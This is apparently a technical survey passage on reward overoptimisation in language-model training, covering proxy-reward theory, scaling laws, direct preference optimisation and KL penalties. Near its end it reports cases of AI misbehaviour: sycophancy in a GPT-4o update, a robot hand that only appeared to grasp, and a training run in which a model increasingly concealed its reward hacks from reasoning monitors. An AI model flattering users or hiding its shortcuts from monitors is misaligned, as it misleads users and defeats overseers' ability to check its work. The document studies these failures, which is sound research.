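A proxy may measure some things correctly and leave others out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this case as a world with L attributes that a person values. Increasing any attribute raises the true reward but also uses more of a limited resource, so past some point one attribute can grow only at the expense of another. The proxy increases with each attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L. The optimiser keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

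If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could still raise the proxy score by slightly lowering an omitted attribute and spending the freed resource on one that the proxy includes.

One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure than well-being, so the proxy includes only those two.

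Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, revenue and quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and the optimiser treats the two attributes in each pair equally.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy contains no noise and values both of its attributes correctly, yet optimising it raises the true reward from 16 to its maximum of 20 and then lowers it below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this with sensitivity, the true reward gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute. Sensitivity starts at 0.5 for revenue and quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so shifting resources to revenue and quality raises the true reward. When all four attributes reach 5,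 their sensitivities are equal, and any further shift loses more true reward than it gains.

The loss in this example is limited because the attributes cannot fall below zero. The main theorem shows that the loss has no limit if, for every level u, the set of feasible states with a true reward of at least u is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad. Optimising any incomplete proxy then pushes the true reward below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designers choose and whichever algorithm does the optimising.

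The condition holds, for instance, if the true reward and the resource cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and an extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed amount. These assumptions are familiar in economics, but the model also assumes that every attribute competes for the same resource, so it leaves out attributes that improve together. If clear answers also tended to be accurate, a proxy that omitted accuracy might do little harm.

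In the same model, true reward would not fall if the optimiser had to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, because any gain on a suitable proxy would then be an equal gain in true reward. This is hard to enforce when the set of omitted attributes is large and unknown. People could instead regularly replace the proxy with one that covers the attributes that are currently most sensitive. Each replacement improves true reward if the optimiser moves slowly enough and never wastes resources. Without the second assumption, the optimiser might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only policy with a guarantee would be to switch it off at once.

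Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply a related 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom to AI systems. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort between several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into the rest and that total quality is below the best achievable. They call this reward hacking, though the shortfall may be small. Suppose the agent has one unit of effort to divide between two equally valuable dimensions, quality on each is the square root of the effort spent, and the agent responds half to the evaluation and half to what the designer really wants. If the evaluation covers only one dimension, the agent puts 80% of its effort there, and total quality is 1.34 instead of 1.41.

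They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need separate checks. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. However, most of the unchecked dimensions may matter very little.

### Policies as points and rewards as directions

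Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation that applies to any proxy in a task with finitely many states and actions. They treat each policy's occupancy measure, its list of state–action frequencies, as a point in a space with many dimensions. For a single prompt, the list contains the probability of each possible response. Together, the points form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners are deterministic policies. In the medical example, which has three responses, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are the policies that always give A, always give B and always give C.

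A policy's true reward is a sum weighted by these frequencies, so the true reward function is a direction in this space, and policies further in that direction have more true reward. The proxy is another direction. If the angle between the two is zero, they rank all policies identically. If it is less than 90°, a step straight in the proxy's direction always raises the true reward.

The true reward can start to fall once the policy reaches a face of the polytope. A policy reaches a face when it completely stops taking some action in some state, because the action's frequency cannot fall below zero. The optimiser can then only move along the face, in the direction that raises the proxy score fastest.

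The polytope can be pictured as a field on a map, with the proxy pointing due north and the true reward pointing 30° east of north. While the optimiser moves north, each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy score and 0.87 to the true reward. It then reaches a wall and has to follow it 70° west of north. Each unit now adds 0.34 to the proxy score but lowers the true reward by 0.17, because the new direction is 100° away from the true reward's direction. If the true reward had pointed only 10° east of north, it would still have risen by 0.17 per unit along the wall.

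Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rate at which the proxy score rises never increases along the path of steepest ascent. The path therefore tends to turn further from the proxy's direction, and true reward becomes more likely to fall the longer optimisation continues, even though the proxy's error stays the same.

To find out how common such falls are, they generated many small environments, including grids, trees and randomly connected sets of up to 512 states. For each environment they drew two random reward functions and used one as the true reward. They made ten proxies by mixing the two in different proportions, and optimised each proxy with gradually increasing strength. The true reward rose at first and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points.

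This percentage counts even tiny falls and depends on how the experimenters chose their proxies. They mixed the true reward with a random one, which nobody does to pick a real proxy, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often real training fails. The experiment is better evidence that the true reward can fall without an elaborate cause. In further tests, proxies at a larger angle to the true reward led to larger falls, but the angle explained only about 8% of the variation in their size. That fits the geometric account, in which the position of the walls also matters. The number of states made no significant difference.

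### Stopping before the true reward can fall

The geometry leads to a rule for when to stop optimising the proxy. If the developers know only that the direction of the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy's, they should stop as soon as the gain in proxy score per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector, measured within the space of the polytope.

On the map, a stretch of path at an angle φ to north adds cos φ to the proxy score per unit of length. In the worst case, the true reward points θ to the other side of north, at an angle of θ + φ to the path. Following the path then lowers the true reward if θ + φ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. When θ = 30°, the threshold sin θ is 0.5, so the optimiser stops at the wall, where the proxy gain drops to 0.34 per unit. When θ = 10°, the threshold is 0.17, so the optimiser continues.

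The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment. But it guards against every direction the true reward could have within θ of the proxy, although only one of them is the actual direction. If the true reward had pointed 30° west of north instead of 30° east, following the wall would have added 0.77 per unit, and the rule would have missed all of that gain. Karwowski and colleagues measured how much true reward the rule lost in this way in each type of environment. The ranges cover two ways of setting the strength of optimisation.

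| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grid with a path free of penalties | 41% | 36–37% |
| Plain grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random connections | 10% | 0.1% |

These losses are large, given that the true reward fell in only about a fifth of cases. Even among those cases, the line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to their results implies that stopping early helped on average only if the fall exceeded about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies. They recommend the method when avoiding a fall is essential. The loss from stopping early was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

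### Whether developers can know the angle

Someone has to supply θ. If the value is too large, the rule merely stops too early, but if it is too small, the outcome can in the worst case be as bad as with no rule at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate θ from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or by comparing the proxy with expensive evaluations of the true reward, such as expert judgements.

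More data does not always bring the proxy closer to the true reward, although the first suggestion assumes it does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a case in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, although she dislikes their taste. An assistant that learns from her choices may conclude that she enjoys vegetables, and so mistake a means for an end.

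In Marklund and colleagues' formal version, people compare single steps from the same state and choose according to the long-run value of the state each step leads to. The standard method of fitting a reward model assumes that they choose according to immediate reward. The researchers prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals the long-run value plus a constant. Collecting more comparisons would not correct this error and would only make developers more confident in the wrong reward.

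An environment with three states shows how much damage optimising an imperfect proxy can do. The agent starts in a common state worth 0, passes through an intermediate state worth −1, and reaches a goal worth, say, 20, after which it returns to the common state. If it takes about 100 steps on average to leave the common state, the round trip earns about 0.2 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +1. Staying in that state forever then earns 1 per step under the proxy, far more than the round trip, but −1 per step under the true reward, which is the worst result possible in this environment. This happens even though the angle between the proxy and the true reward, measured in terms of how often the agent visits each state, is only about 5°.

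Marklund and colleagues concede that their exact definition of this error is probably too strict for real settings, and their general theorem covers only this small environment. The problem also requires a state that is valuable as a means, easy to stay in and bad in itself. Still, the example shows that only a very tight bound on θ rules out the worst policy as the proxy's optimum.

Comparing the proxy with expert judgements can give a misleading estimate of the angle between the proxy and the true reward. For a single prompt, the cosine of this angle equals the correlation between the two rewards when every possible response counts equally. In the medical example the correlation is −0.91 and the angle is 155°, so the proxy points almost opposite to the true reward. But experts who judged the starting policy's outputs would find a correlation of 0.70 and infer an angle of 46°, because they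 would hardly ever see C. For a real language model, the angle depends mainly on responses that nobody has rated, because almost all possible responses are gibberish.

Karwowski and colleagues also sketch a way to use the rule that gives up less reward. Whenever the rule would halt training, the developers consult an expensive source of information about the true reward, obtain a better proxy and a smaller θ, and continue. This procedure provably ends at the best policy if the values of θ are valid and shrink to zero.

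## How the true reward rises and falls as optimisation increases

Developers can hardly measure the angle that the stopping rule needs, because they cannot observe the true reward. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing a true reward that they can compute. Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human choices for InstructGPT. Researchers call such a substitute a gold reward model. Its score is defined as the true reward, so experimenters can compute the true reward of any response at any stage of optimisation. Human judgements would have cost too much, because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements.

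### Optimising against a proxy of a gold model

A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the researchers labelled the response that the gold model scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They also trained two smaller proxies, but dropped them because both were barely better than chance at predicting which response the gold model scored higher.

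They then optimised against each proxy in two ways, by best-of-n with n up to 60,000 and by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation, and tracked the proxy and gold scores. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

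These curves average over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" out of ten draws, with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 draws, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Out of 30,000 draws, it picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

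### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root is natural because the divergence grows with the square of a small change. If a policy raises the probability of one of two equally likely responses from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε, the divergence is about 2ε², so d is proportional to ε. For the gold score R they found

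R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), a divergence of α²/(4β²) nats, and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's location.) The score returns to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times that at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is βe^(α/β − 1). The score returns to zero at a divergence e² ≈ 7.4 times that at the peak.

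With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the peak lies at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 draws by the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. The example for reinforcement learning uses α = 0.6 and β = 0.2.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
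| 10 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | – | 1.48 |
| 100 | – | 1.39 |
| 403 | – | 0 |

With these numbers, best-of-n is hard to overdo. Reaching ten nats takes 60,000 draws, more than 40 times as many as the peak requires, yet the gold score is only 7% below its maximum. Bringing it back to zero would take about 200 billion draws. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, since optimising further only takes more training steps.

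Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000 draws, where the formula still fitted well. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Alternatives with a finite slope either predicted worse at large divergences or needed another coefficient.

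The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, so the researchers attribute the difference between its slope and α to selecting on noise, and β mostly to extremal errors.

To use the formulas, a developer has to estimate α and β from measurements of the true reward. The proxy score alone would not be enough, and Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that predicted the proxy score satisfactorily. But the developer could have people rate outputs at a few small divergences and extrapolate to the peak, provided the formula for the true reward holds for that system.

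### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a later peak. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. In reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across sizes, and only β fell. The location of the reinforcement-learning peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small reduction in β moves it much further out. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.175 moves this peak from 55 to 129 nats and raises the gold score there from 1.48 to 1.99. The same reduction moves the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 to 8.2 nats.

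More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to 0.684, but a single pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether that loss comes from their size or their data.

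When Gao and colleagues replaced the policy of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold score was nearly the same. The larger policy did not seem to exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner, even though a more capable policy might be expected to. It started from a higher gold score and gained less. The comparison is weak evidence about very capable policies because it covers only two sizes, both far smaller than current systems.

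Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning also had an unexpected effect. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like early stopping, making training settle at a smaller divergence that it would otherwise have passed through. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their method also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This limit appeared to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they could not explain why.

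Divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Best-of-n diverges by only about ln n nats, whereas in reinforcement learning without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also diverge in ways that affect neither score, for instance by preferring one synonym to another. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its peak gold score was higher.

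### The most that a KL budget can buy

The formulas describe the results of one set of experiments. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study the largest possible gain in true reward, given a KL budget K and M comparisons. They find that it grows as the square root of the smaller of K and ln M.

The part about K has a short proof. Suppose the true rewards of the starting policy's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let π be any policy within K nats of the starting policy π₀. For any function f of the response, define a new distribution q that multiplies each starting probability by e^f and rescales the results to add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative, so

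0 ≤ KL(π‖q) = KL(π‖π₀) − E_π[f] + ln E_π₀[e^f].

Rearranging gives E_π[f] ≤ K + ln E_π₀[e^f]. Now let f = t(r − μ) for some positive number t. For a normal variable, the average of e^(t(r − μ)) is e^(t²σ²/2). Writing Δ for the gain in true reward over the starting policy, we get tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(K/2). Therefore

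Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

Two nats of optimisation can raise the true reward by at most two standard deviations and eight nats by at most four, so doubling this limit takes four times as many nats. The proof assumes nothing about the proxy, and the bound applies even to a policy chosen with full knowledge of the true reward. Such a policy can nearly reach the bound. At 6.25 nats the limit is 3.5 standard deviations, and choosing the response with the highest true reward out of 1,400 gains about 3.3. The bound does depend on the true reward being normally distributed, which makes very high values extremely rare.

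For the part about M, Aouad and colleagues treat the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from the same normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and under this assumption they reveal nothing about any other. If a fraction p of all responses are suitable answers to a given prompt, the best a policy can do is to find the highest of about 2pM rewards. The expected maximum of N normal variables is at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, and a careful version of the argument gives

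Δ ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

A suitable choice of comparisons provably gets close to the limit. For large budgets, comparing every pair among √(2M) responses gains at least about 1/√2 of the smaller of the two bounds. This holds even if the labels follow the noisy Bradley–Terry model.

They advise letting the KL budget grow in proportion to ln(pM). With p = 1/2, the two bounds meet at 6.4 nats for 600 comparisons and at 12.6 nats for 300,000. So 500 times as much data allows about twice the budget, and raises the largest possible gain by only 40%.

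### A ceiling instead of a fall

The theory explains why gains slow down, but not why the true reward falls. Its main construction defines the proxy as the expected true reward of each response, given all the recorded comparisons. For any policy chosen using those comparisons, the average proxy score therefore equals the expected true reward. A larger budget allows more policies, so the highest average proxy score cannot fall, and neither can the expected true reward. The curve flattens once the comparisons provide no more information.

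Such a proxy corrects for uncertainty before optimisation begins. Suppose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a single measurement adds noise with a variance of 1. An option that scores 2 on its only measurement then has an expected true reward of 1, so it ranks below an option that many measurements have placed at 1.5, despite its higher raw score. Ordinary reward-model training does not guarantee this correction, and response C in the medical example received a confident score without any evidence. Aouad and colleagues warn that too large a budget risks overoptimisation, which is sensible for real proxies but does not follow from their theorem.

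### Testing the effect of more comparisons

Their experiment follows the design of Gao and colleagues with newer and larger models. The gold model is the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Another Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts that people had given chatbots, and the researchers formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They applied each proxy to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

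For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M, so returns to data clearly diminish faster than either of the latter two would imply. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the fit for √(ln M). With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's own ranking, ln M fitted this proxy slightly better. With noiseless labels, √(ln M) fitted detectably better for the two larger proxies. With noisy labels, there was again no detectable difference between the two fits for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy under the second method of optimisation, which reweights the responses exponentially by their proxy scores.

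This ambiguity is expected because ln M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and √(ln M) is almost linear in ln M over so short a range. The two forms diverge slowly beyond that. If both are fitted to the same gain over this range, a further 500-fold increase in data, to 150 million comparisons, would add the same gain again under ln M and 77% of it under √(ln M). This difference hardly matters for most practical decisions.

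The fits are weaker evidence for the theory itself. In the model, comparisons give no information about responses that nobody compared, but in the experiment every test response was new, so all of the gain came from generalisation. The fraction p is meant to represent this generalisation, but only in a stylised way. The researchers also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, from two up to 1,000, so the curve may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. They used the proxies only to select or reweight responses from a fixed pool, and never trained a policy against them.

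### Methods without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on recorded choices. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The best policy under a given reward and KL penalty determines that reward up to a constant for each prompt, so DPO writes the reward as r̂(x, y) = τ ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where τ is the KL coefficient, the penalty per nat of divergence. With this expression in the Bradley–Terry loss, training adjusts only the policy's probabilities. The policy still contains the proxy implicitly.

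The true reward can still rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven KL coefficients for each of the three. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, and used this in place of a gold score.

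For all three methods, this win rate first rose and then fell as the KL budget increased. With a large budget, models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as their divergence kept growing. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. The largest declined little or not at all with IPO, which also kept divergence lower than the other methods did. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so a preference for long summaries was not the only cause.

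Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in d, but don't favour either formula over the other.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that are missing from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the starting policy gives them equal probability, and the dataset contains two comparisons of y₁ and y₂, with each winning once. The loss depends only on the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂), and any policy that gives both the same probability minimises it. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore has the same loss as one that gives each 1% and the unseen y₃ 98%. In a small artificial task where the dataset held a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial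 probability to sequences outside the data.

Checks on the training data did not predict falls in the win rate. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the implicit reward predicted people's choices had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

### Whether a gold model can stand in for people

All these experiments use a gold model to judge the result, and that model may be wrong. In the riddle above, the gold model scored the pothole answer higher than "A sponge", which many people would dispute. Gold models and proxies are also similar networks, so they may make the same mistakes. If both overrate confident nonsense, the gold score will keep rising after people have begun to find the answers worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and add that their set-up leaves out another source of loss, the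 difference between what labellers choose and what they really want. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball, and a gold-model experiment would count this as success if the gold model scored it highly.

The basic pattern also appears when humans, rather than gold models, judge the outputs. Two years before the gold-model experiments, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported human ratings of summaries from policies that OpenAI had optimised to different degrees against a reward model. Moderate optimisation made the summaries better and strong optimisation made them worse, although the predicted preference kept rising. The gold-model experiments added enough cheap measurements to fit curves, but the exact shape of those curves remains uncertain for human judgement.

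Deployed systems have shown that what users approve of can differ from what is good for them. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

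Before release, offline evaluations were generally positive, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, so part of the test relied on the same kind of signal as the training and could hardly reveal faults in that signal. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the failure to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

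In this case, optimising a proxy that people had supplied themselves led to a model that OpenAI judged worse than the one it replaced. A gold-model experiment cannot show this. However, the case does not let us plot true reward against optimisation, because OpenAI changed several things at once and nobody outside the company knows how well the model served users' real interests as training increased.

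Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Under such pressure, a model can score better by no longer mentioning its shortcuts, even if it takes just as many. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

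The behaviour had improved a great deal judging by the written reasoning, but the solutions had got worse. If hacks increased in proportion to the telltale features, hacks that the model didn't mention became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible in training, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning very probably caused the model to leave hacks unmentioned. It is less clear whether that pressure also caused the increase in hacking, since models can learn more shortcuts during training for other reasons.

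## How a KL constraint to the starting policy works

Developers who can measure only the proxy cannot tell when the true reward starts to fall. A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from the starting policy. Developers can calculate this penalty without knowing the true reward, because it depends only on the probabilities that the two policies give to the same text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues adopted the penalty from earlier work when they trained GPT-2 on human choices in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and InstructGPT's developers kept it.

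### The penalised objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, the objective is the average proxy score minus a price for divergence:

F(π) = Ĵ(π) − β KL(π‖π₀).

The KL coefficient β, in points of proxy score per nat, is the τ of the DPO formula and has nothing to do with the β in Gao and colleagues' curves. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r̂/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

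π_β(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y|x) e^(r̂(x, y)/β).

To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the proxy score, which gives r̂ = β ln(π_β/π₀) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π gives

F(π) = β Σ π ln(π_β/π₀) + β ln Z − β Σ π ln(π/π₀) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if π equals π_β, so any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β KL(π‖π_β). *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this equality for tasks with many steps.

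The formula is easiest to interpret as a rule about odds. For two responses to the same prompt,

π_β(y₁) / π_β(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] × e^((r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂))/β).

A one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A response that the starting policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that responses with equal rewards keep their starting ratio. If the starting policy writes one correct proof ten times as often as another with the same reward, the optimal policy does too.

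In the medical example, the rule gives the following policies.

| β | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.103 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.180 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.735 | 0.220 | 0.045 | 0.20 | 0.398 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.159 | 0.646 | 3.96 | 2.744 | −2.43 |
| Limit as β shrinks to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.91 | 4 | −4 |

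At β = 2, B gains about 5 percentage points and C about half a point. Each point of C lowers the true reward four times as much as a point of B raises it, but the true reward still rises overall. At β = 1, B gains 12 points and C more than 4, and the true reward drops below its starting value. The true reward is highest near β = 1.8, at just over 0.125, and falls below the starting policy's 0.095 at about β = 1.17.

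If the proxy had scored C correctly at −4, a much lower coefficient would have been better. At β = 0.1, the policy would then have given B more than 99.9% of the time, but with the actual proxy it almost always gives C. The right coefficient therefore depends on how wrong the proxy is about responses that the starting policy rarely gives, which developers do not know.

### The starting policy as a prior

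Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the same formula as Bayesian inference in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Bayesian inference multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, then rescales the results to obtain posterior probabilities. Here the starting policy is the prior, e^(r̂/β) is the likelihood, and π_β is the posterior.

Subtracting a constant from every score so that none is above zero makes e^(r̂/β) a proper probability. In the medical example, the scores become −4 for A, −3 for B and 0 for C. At β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.018, 0.050 and 1. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.0165, 0.0049 and 0.001, and C's share of the total is 0.045, as in the table. A smaller β makes the evidence stronger. Halving it squares every likelihood, which has the same effect as observing the same evidence twice.

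Training with the KL penalty amounts to variational inference, the search for the distribution closest to a posterior that can't be computed directly. Korbak and colleagues use this to explain a benefit of the penalty that doesn't depend on errors in the proxy. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest score, even if the score is perfectly accurate. A chatbot trained this way would undergo what they call distribution collapse, giving one fixed reply to each prompt and losing the original model's variety and any information about its uncertainty.

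Their Bayesian reading also distinguishes between specifying the wrong posterior and specifying the right one but failing to reach it. An inaccurate proxy specifies the wrong posterior, so better training only brings the policy closer to the wrong target. The Bayesian reading does not make the evidence trustworthy, because the formula gives C's score, which came from extrapolation, the same weight as a score based on a thousand comparisons. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account so far offers limited guidance on settings such as β.

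### From a price to a budget

Developers can also impose the constraint as a cap on KL divergence, and the two forms have the same solutions. If π_β lies K nats from the starting policy, it has the highest proxy score of any policy within K nats. Every other policy in that range has a penalty no larger than π_β's, so one with a higher proxy score would also have a higher penalised score, which is impossible because π_β maximises that score. The coefficient β is also the rate at which the best achievable proxy score rises as the cap is loosened. In the table, going from β = 2 to β = 1 raises the proxy score by 0.218 for an extra 0.175 nats, or 1.25 points per nat, which lies between the two values of β.

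The effect of the coefficient β depends on the scale of the proxy's scores. If developers multiply all scores by ten, they must also multiply β by ten to get the same policy. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled their reward model so that its scores on the starting policy's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used a fixed β of 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

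Even on a fixed scale, two training runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust the price:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1e).

If the target KL divergence from the starting policy is 10 nats and the policy is at 12 or more, the penalty coefficient β rises by 2% per update. If the policy stays there, β doubles after 35 updates. The target was 6 nats for writing vivid descriptions and 10 for continuing stories in a positive tone.

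An adaptive KL coefficient can also disrupt training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run with this kind of controller in which the reward began to drop midway, because the policy had moved far from the starting policy and the penalty came to dominate the reward. Without any KL control, both the reward and the divergence went higher. The reward was the proxy's score, so the comparison gives little evidence about which policy was better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adjusts the coefficient by the sign of its reward signal instead of a KL target. Its reward comes from a pair of teacher models and has an unknown scale, so no single coefficient would suit every pair.

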